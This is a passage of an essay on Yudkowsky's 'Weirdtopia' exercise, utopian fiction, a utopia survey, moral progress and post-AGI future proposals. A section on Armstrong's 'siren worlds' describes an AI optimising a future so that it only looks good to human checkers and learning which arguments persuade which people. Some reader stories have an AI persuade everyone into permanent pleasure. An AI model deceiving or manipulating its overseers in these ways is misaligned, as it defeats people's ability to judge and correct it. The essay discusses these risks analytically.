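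Nearly all of this makes people more capable, and it keeps the challenges that other utopias remove. Lafferty's disapproving narrators say that the rule about specialists keeps the Camiroi from benefiting fully from progress. Their objection is reasonable, since a family with a difficult illness needs a surgeon who has done the operation many times. Worse, a few of the children in the schools die. Lafferty is at least open about this, but the schools could presumably prevent these deaths and still teach children to read slowly.

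Neal Stephenson's novel *Anathem* (2008) only partly resembles Yudkowsky's secret science, though some readers found the two almost the same. Its scholars live in walled communities that open their gates to outsiders once a year, decade, century or millennium. Yudkowsky hides science so that everyone can discover it, while Stephenson's scholars study and argue together, and most people outside the walls take no part. Life inside is demanding and makes people formidable, but the arrangement offers much less to everyone else.

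Yudkowsky tried something harsher in his novella *Three Worlds Collide*, published a few weeks after the exercise. Its far-future humans have legalized non-consensual sex. The ship's commander considers the old ban quaint and boring, while a much older man who remembers the ancient world tells him that his generation nearly overthrew the government over the change. The law is shocking, but the story gives little reason to think it is better. The only benefit the commander mentions is more exciting flirtation, and no one describes an ordinary day for a person who is afraid.

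An admirer of the novella wrote a weirdtopian story too, called "Round Robin", in which men move from household to household while the women stay with the children. One reader thought the story would look like a horrible dystopia if the author had included what the men felt on leaving their children. The author didn't disagree, but replied that the men could keep in touch, and that the custom might have grown out of villages where everyone helps to raise the children. Another reader answered that children in such villages still know who their mother is and where they live. This reader also couldn't imagine people in apartment blocks and suburbs developing the same habit.

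### What a survey can show

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, collected descriptions of utopia from existing writings and added some of his own. He then surveyed several hundred people through Positly, a service that recruits participants for online studies. They rated the descriptions on a five-point scale, and no utopia averaged as high as 4.

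A world organized around freedom got the best score. People there can do whatever they like so long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life, and everyone can afford whatever they want. Karnofsky hadn't expected it to win, because the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. A utopia he had written around government scored very poorly. The freedom world still scored below 4, even though its description stated outright that everyone felt happy and fulfilled and had strong friendships.

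Single features scored much higher than whole worlds. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry" scored at least 4.5, as did the absence of violent conflict and of discrimination by race or gender. People agree much more about what they want to be rid of than about what should replace it.

Karnofsky argues that utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict, and people get much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships from struggling with something. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of living in detail, and those will suit only a few readers. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they couldn't easily name, and notice that something is missing. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community where people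 work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, chess and tennis. Each detail sounded like an improvement to Karnofsky, but he pictured himself playing tennis half-heartedly and wondering what it was all for. Leaving out the details doesn't solve the problem, because a world described only as free is hard to picture.

A weirdtopia may not seem dull, and Joe's morality police certainly wouldn't. But a weirdtopia is alien on purpose, and many of the worlds readers proposed are also homogeneous. Even a good one is therefore likely to score badly at first sight, as is a world that is merely horrible, so a low average score isn't enough to distinguish them.

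The average also combines answers from people with different values. A world without trade is a weirdtopia for someone who loves markets and might be a plain utopia for someone who hates them, so a survey that averages their ratings measures neither reaction.

The pace of change can also affect how people judge a society. Karnofsky thinks that much of the modern world would horrify a person from 300 years ago, but that someone who lived through the changes one at a time might feel fine about them. This is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but later approval can also mislead, because people can get used to bad conditions and a society that alters minds can make its citizens approve of anything. One reader offered a world in which everyone has become a thing that feels only pleasure and, strangely, doesn't find this horrible. Someone replied that this isn't strange, because these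 beings are defined that way.

A better survey could ask people to rate an ordinary day rather than a summary, or show everyone the strange custom but give only half of them the reason for it. Comparing the two groups would show whether the reason changes anyone's mind and which people it leaves unmoved, but someone would still have to judge whether the reason was good.

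## What a good answer shows about values after advanced AI

Yudkowsky expects a better world to repel people at first, mainly because of how people from different periods would see each other's worlds. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he imagines dropping Benjamin Franklin into the early 21st century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be disgusted and frightened. He thinks anyone who doubts this overestimates how normal their own time is. The past looks just as strange to us. A man may slap a woman in a film from 1950, and setting a cat on fire was a popular entertainment in the 16th century.

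If some of the changes that improved the world would horrify a thoughtful person from the 18th century, some further improvements will probably horrify us. A utopia with nothing upsetting in it therefore probably leaves some improvements out. But a change isn't necessarily an improvement because it upsets us. Yudkowsky writes that the vast majority of possible changes lead towards disorder and that very few discomforts come from things getting better, so nobody can design a good future by asking what would scare them.

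### Who says the world improved?

A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* asked how we know that moral thinking has improved since Franklin's time. Perhaps parts of the modern world would horrify Franklin because they are horrifying, and his moral thinking was better than ours. We would find it hard to tell, because we grew up with the morals of our own time.

One reader replied that people's deepest values have hardly changed since the Enlightenment, so Franklin would object only to things that really are bad, such as nuclear bombs, or to the loss of taboos that had kept people from living by those values. Someone answered that the people who held the taboos probably counted them among their deepest values. Another reader defended a weaker claim, that only some of the shocking changes have to be improvements.

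Another comment granted this but pointed out that the least disputed improvements, such as vaccines, are the least likely to disgust Franklin. He lost a four-year-old son to smallpox in 1736 and bitterly regretted not having had him inoculated. This is awkward for Yudkowsky because the changes that would shock Franklin most are often the ones people still argue about.

A commenter in a 2012 LessWrong thread, *Utopian hope versus reality*, went further and challenged others to name one change in culture or norms that a man from the past would approve of. The commenter argued that the man would be dismayed because his values had nearly died out, and that calling the new world scary but better would miss his point. Telling him that people are now warm, healthy and well travelled would be like telling us the same about paperclip maximizers, the stock example of AIs with a worthless goal.

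The appearance of progress may also depend on which cases people count. Gwern Branwen's *The Narrowing Circle* questions the popular idea that people have steadily extended moral concern to more beings. Leaving out the contrary cases would make the trend look clearer than it is, and people's beliefs about which beings exist have changed along with their ethics. Someone who thinks we owe duties to our dead ancestors would say that moral concern has narrowed.

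These objections don't show that the comfortable utopia is right, because if our standards are unreliable, our picture of an ideal society probably contains mistakes too. But they do remove any confidence that a better world would shock us by taking recent moral trends further. One reply to the original objection noted that such a world might shock us by going back to something Franklin would have found reassuring.

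### When a change of ideals is a good sign

In the *Laws*, Yudkowsky treats changed ideals as a sign that a writer is doing the exercise properly. But a writer's ideals can change either because they have noticed something they used to overlook or because they have spent a long time with an attractive story.

Robin Hanson, commenting on *Eutopia is Scary*, told Yudkowsky to treat the surprising appeal of his invented world as evidence against the ideals it violated. Yudkowsky replied that he had. The appeal is good evidence about Yudkowsky's own values, and suggests that he cared about discovery more than his ideals allowed. But it does little to show that the world would work, because a writer decides what goes wrong in a story.

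Another commenter's change of mind is more informative because it happened in real life rather than in a story. In 2009 they guessed that the future would do away with sexual fidelity or jealousy, and expected to be disgusted and afraid if they woke up there. Less than two years later, they were happily in an open relationship. They had reflected on their own jealousy and decided they didn't approve of it as a motive. They also thought open relationships were better designed, because a new attraction didn't have to become a crisis.

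The reader, who had only a couple of months' experience at the time, doubted this account and suspected that their brain was still putting together the most flattering version of events. Someone else who shared the ideal had seen jealousy end one of their relationships, and wondered how many people could make it work. Still, the reader had given reasons that other people could dispute, and had tried something that might have gone badly.

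Franklin's views changed in a similar way. In 1763, after visiting a school for black children in Philadelphia, he wrote that he had a higher opinion of their abilities than ever before. He had once owned slaves, but by the end of his life he was president of an abolition society. The visit corrected a factual belief, which a story can do only if its author already knows the belief is wrong.

A writer can at least check whether the reason still works without the story. "People enjoy finding things out for themselves" is persuasive without robes or torches. If only a wish to live among those characters remains, the appeal probably came from the story.

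Yudkowsky was wary of that wish. The *Laws* end with a warning that picturing much better worlds in detail can "suck out your soul like an emotional vacuum cleaner". He had explained the danger more fully on 16 January 2009, four days after posting the exercise. People most need hope when they have just been hit hard, which is also when the real world looks most painful and the imagined one most seductive. He advised them to keep their hopes for the future vague and to compare their lives with the past instead. His main worry was that daydreams would drain the energy people need to improve their lives, but the same pull can also distort their judgement, so that someone miserable at work may find almost any vivid alternative convincing.

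In one answer to *Building Weirdtopia*, the greatest fun is changing one's values and exploring the new ones from the inside. An AI changes people back after a set time, even if they no longer want to return. The limit is three years for love and one minute for existence as a thing that feels only pleasure. These limits are sensible because altered people's approval of their new values proves little, although the same is true of their approval of the values they started with.

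### Worlds selected for looking good

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a related trap in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, posted on LessWrong on 7 April 2014. Suppose a powerful AI searches through possible futures and picks the one that looks best on everything people can check. That world may actually be good, or it may only look good because all the effort has gone into the parts people check. Armstrong calls the second kind a marketing world, or a siren world if it is deliberately designed to hide something terrible behind an attractive surface. The harder the AI searches, the more likely it is to find one, because a world that doesn't have to be good can be optimised entirely for appearance.

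This problem also applies to a weirdtopia, even though it looks bad at first. The reader chooses it only after hearing the explanation, when it has started to look better than the Utopia, so the choice still depends on appearances.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that 1,000 of a million possible worlds are really better than ours, and that a tenth of these good worlds and a thousandth of the others would win a careful reader over. That makes 100 good worlds and 999 others, so a world that has won the reader over has about a 9% chance of being good. Now keep only the worlds that also repelled the reader at first. If this removes half of each group, the chance is still 9%. It rises only if, among the worlds that persuade, the good ones are more likely to repel at first, and nobody has shown that they are.

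Early disgust may even make readers less careful, because overcoming a strong reaction can feel like having already examined the idea critically.

The exercise is fairly safe when people do it because someone filling in a blank line tries only a handful of ideas, which is rarely enough to find a world that fools everybody. An AI could try billions and learn which arguments persuade which people. Armstrong suggested limiting the search and accepting a future that is good enough rather than the one that looks best. By the same reasoning, people can learn a lot from a weirdtopia about what their ideals leave out, but they would be unwise to let an AI search for the most convincing one and then build it.

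### Today's ideals in the hands of an AI

Yudkowsky's Utopia and Dystopia for cognition leave out an important danger. In the Utopia, everyone can have brain implants with clearly labelled dangerous buttons, and AIs far more powerful than people don't hurt anyone who hasn't signed a consent form and clicked "Yes" three times. In the Dystopia, a badly designed AI has killed everyone and is turning the universe into paperclips. The two differ in whether AIs respect human wishes, but neither includes an AI that does what people want so effectively that they never get the chance to want something better. If such an AI had enforced the ideals of Franklin's Philadelphia, later generations might never have been able to correct them.

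Yudkowsky had proposed a way round this in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would act where those wishes agreed, rather than on people's present wishes. He supported the idea with an early version of the Franklin argument, in which Americans of 1800 see the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage.

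The weirdtopia exercise is a small, amateur attempt to find out what the writer would think after further thought. But it adds more imagination than knowledge, and it reflects only one person's views.

Some readers used CEV as an excuse for their weirdtopias. In one answer, a friendly AI finds that CEV requires men and women to live apart. In another, CEV turns everyone into things that feel only pleasure, and the AI persuades them all to accept it. The first writer called the AI "FAIth" and joked that people who have FAIth need no explanation, while people who don't can't understand. Both answers to the exercise are weak because "the AI worked it out" isn't a reason anyone can examine. The joke also raises a problem for CEV, since a correct result might look just as bizarre, and people who couldn't follow the reasoning would have to decide whether to trust the process.

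*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what a plan of this kind has to assume. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) The AI must be able to extract people's preferences and extend them without distortion, and the process must not introduce outside values. Humanity's preferences must also be able to converge on something coherent. If they can't, the AI could extend each person's preferences separately and settle the differences by bargaining.

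The most doubtful assumption is that people's values would converge if they were better informed. The commenter in *Utopian hope versus reality* found it strange that some LessWrong users expected a better-informed person from the past to share their values, since particular historical forces shaped so much of recent moral change. If the commenter is right, extending Franklin's values might lead to a good world that neither he nor we would have predicted, or to several incompatible ones.

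Strangeness alone doesn't make a future good. *Value is Fragile*, published about two weeks after the exercise, argues that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing worth having. Human values have many parts, and losing even one could remove nearly all of the future's value. An AI that understood pleasure but not boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. A universe of paperclips would be worthless, even though it would be stranger than any weirdtopia in the thread. Secret science is different because it gives up one ideal, openness, for the sake of curiosity, which people already value.

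### Minds that rewrite themselves

One reader of *Building Weirdtopia* predicted that self-modifying people would split into millions of groups, limited only by nobody wanting to be in too small a group. With about 100 people in each, six billion people would form tens of millions of groups. The reader admitted that this might be too many, because many people might choose the same changes. But even far fewer groups would make a shared weirdtopia unlikely.

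Self-modification could also merge people's minds. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes linked brains whose thoughts flow into one another, until large groups share most of their memories and are no longer separate people. It also suggests how someone might drift into permanent contentment without ever choosing it outright, by deciding on a bad day to feel a little better all the time.

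Either way, there may be no one like present-day humans left to live in a weirdtopia written for them. Joe's morality police, for example, would be no use to people who have edited out the thrill of breaking a taboo. One commenter on *Eutopia is Scary* thought the splitting itself might be good. People might specialize in different moralities while the community as a whole stayed on the course set by present human psychology. That would be a weirdtopia to anyone who thinks of moral progress as growing agreement.

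Millions of groups would still need some way to live side by side. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes one family of proposals in which nobody may impose their utopia on anyone else, and the main protection is a right to leave. But someone has to enforce that right, even against the most powerful groups, and nobody can leave the enforcer's territory. The right to leave also brings back the exit signs that Yudkowsky had begun to think mattered mostly to frightened people.

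Another reader imagined a world with much less freedom than ours. The reader argued that if an AI could prove a decision would make someone worse off by that person's own preferences, letting them go ahead would be like letting a child play in traffic. This offends liberal ideals, but there is a real argument for it. However, the argument works only if prediction is near-perfect and people have settled preferences to judge by, and people who can rewrite their preferences don't have settled ones.

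### Bananas

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks most detailed utopias are too small. In a January 2021 essay that links to the exercise, he distinguished concrete utopias, which describe a good future in everyday human terms, from sublime ones, which stress that it is beyond our understanding. The concrete kind usually features people much like us with different property laws or freer sexual customs. Carlsmith borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined great apes considering whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas among the advantages. The apes would have been right about the bananas but would have missed nearly everything else about being human.

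Sublime utopias avoid this mistake but can lose all their content. Eternal union with God is a less parochial idea of heaven than angels singing hymns, but it is harder to look forward to. Carlsmith starts from the best moments people have had, such as moments of love or beauty, and imagines going much further in the same direction. He expects the result to be weird, but thinks that people who really understood it would recognize what they had valued in those moments. He concedes that human values may be too limited for anything so different to matter to us.

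By this standard, most weirdtopias involve only goods that their writers can already appreciate. An ape doing the exercise might write a Utopia with unlimited bananas, a Dystopia with none, and a Weirdtopia where apes hide the bananas for the pleasure of finding them. The Weirdtopia is clever, but it doesn't help the ape imagine music. Yudkowsky asks writers to question their ideals, but not to imagine minds with greater abilities.

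Erik Hoel's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* also relies on recognition, but more strictly, holding as a basic principle that whether we should give a future moral weight depends on whether we find it recognizably human. Secret science would easily pass this test, but merged minds might not. Carlsmith asks what people would recognize if they fully understood the future, which allows more for mistaken first impressions. His test is also much harder to apply, because the people deciding don't yet have that understanding.

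Carlsmith concludes that people shouldn't spend much time now on the details of utopia. He would leave that to "a species much wiser and safer than we are" and concentrate on keeping the possibility open, partly because movements that believed they were building paradise have crushed whoever stood in the way. A weirdtopia would be an especially dangerous blueprint for such a movement, because supporters would expect people to be horrified and could dismiss every protest as the shock that a better world is supposed to cause.

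### Work from 2025 and 2026

Discussions of AI still occasionally cite the exercise. For example, *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, posted on LessWrong on 27 September 2025, links to *Building Weirdtopia*. The larger projects on good futures address the same question by other methods.

The philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays, argues that the question is worth working on. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that futures in which it survives achieve on average 10% of the value of the best possible future. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. This ratio depends heavily on the 10% assumption, and would be much smaller for someone who expects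 survival to bring most of the available value.

MacAskill chooses a low figure because he thinks a world with abundance and freedom could still lose most of its potential value through one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. This is close to the argument of *Value is Fragile*. It is also a reason to look for mistakes inside an attractive utopia, as the weirdtopia exercise does, though MacAskill uses philosophical argument in his essays rather than inventing societies that offend him.

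*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* sorts existing proposals into five overlapping groups. The first extends people's preferences, and the second protects their right to leave. The third relies on abundance to make cooperation worthwhile. The fourth proposes a bargain in which humanity keeps a limited share of the universe and AIs get the rest. The fifth, which includes MacAskill's "viatopia", aims for a safe intermediate state from which wiser people could choose a destination later.

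The bargain with AIs is the most offensive of these to anyone who thinks humans should govern their own future, but that doesn't make it a weirdtopia. Its supporters present it as a way for humanity to survive and flourish within limits. To meet Yudkowsky's standard, they would have to argue that people would be better off with a limited share of the universe than with all of it. They could claim, for example, that a bounded home suits humans better than endless expansion.

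The post also distinguishes proposals that describe a particular future from those that describe conditions or processes meant to produce good results. Most weirdtopias are the first kind, but in *31 Laws of Fun* Yudkowsky had already suggested the second, a world with stable rules that are the same for everyone, so that no powerful being has to arrange individual lives. Under good rules, people could find out for themselves whether they wanted secret science.

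According to the post, most positive visions skip the dangerous period between now and the good future, when AI is advancing and it isn't settled who will hold power. Nearly every answer in the weirdtopia thread skips it too. Yudkowsky never explains who would persuade the world's scientists to stop publishing, or what would happen to the first country whose scientists stopped.
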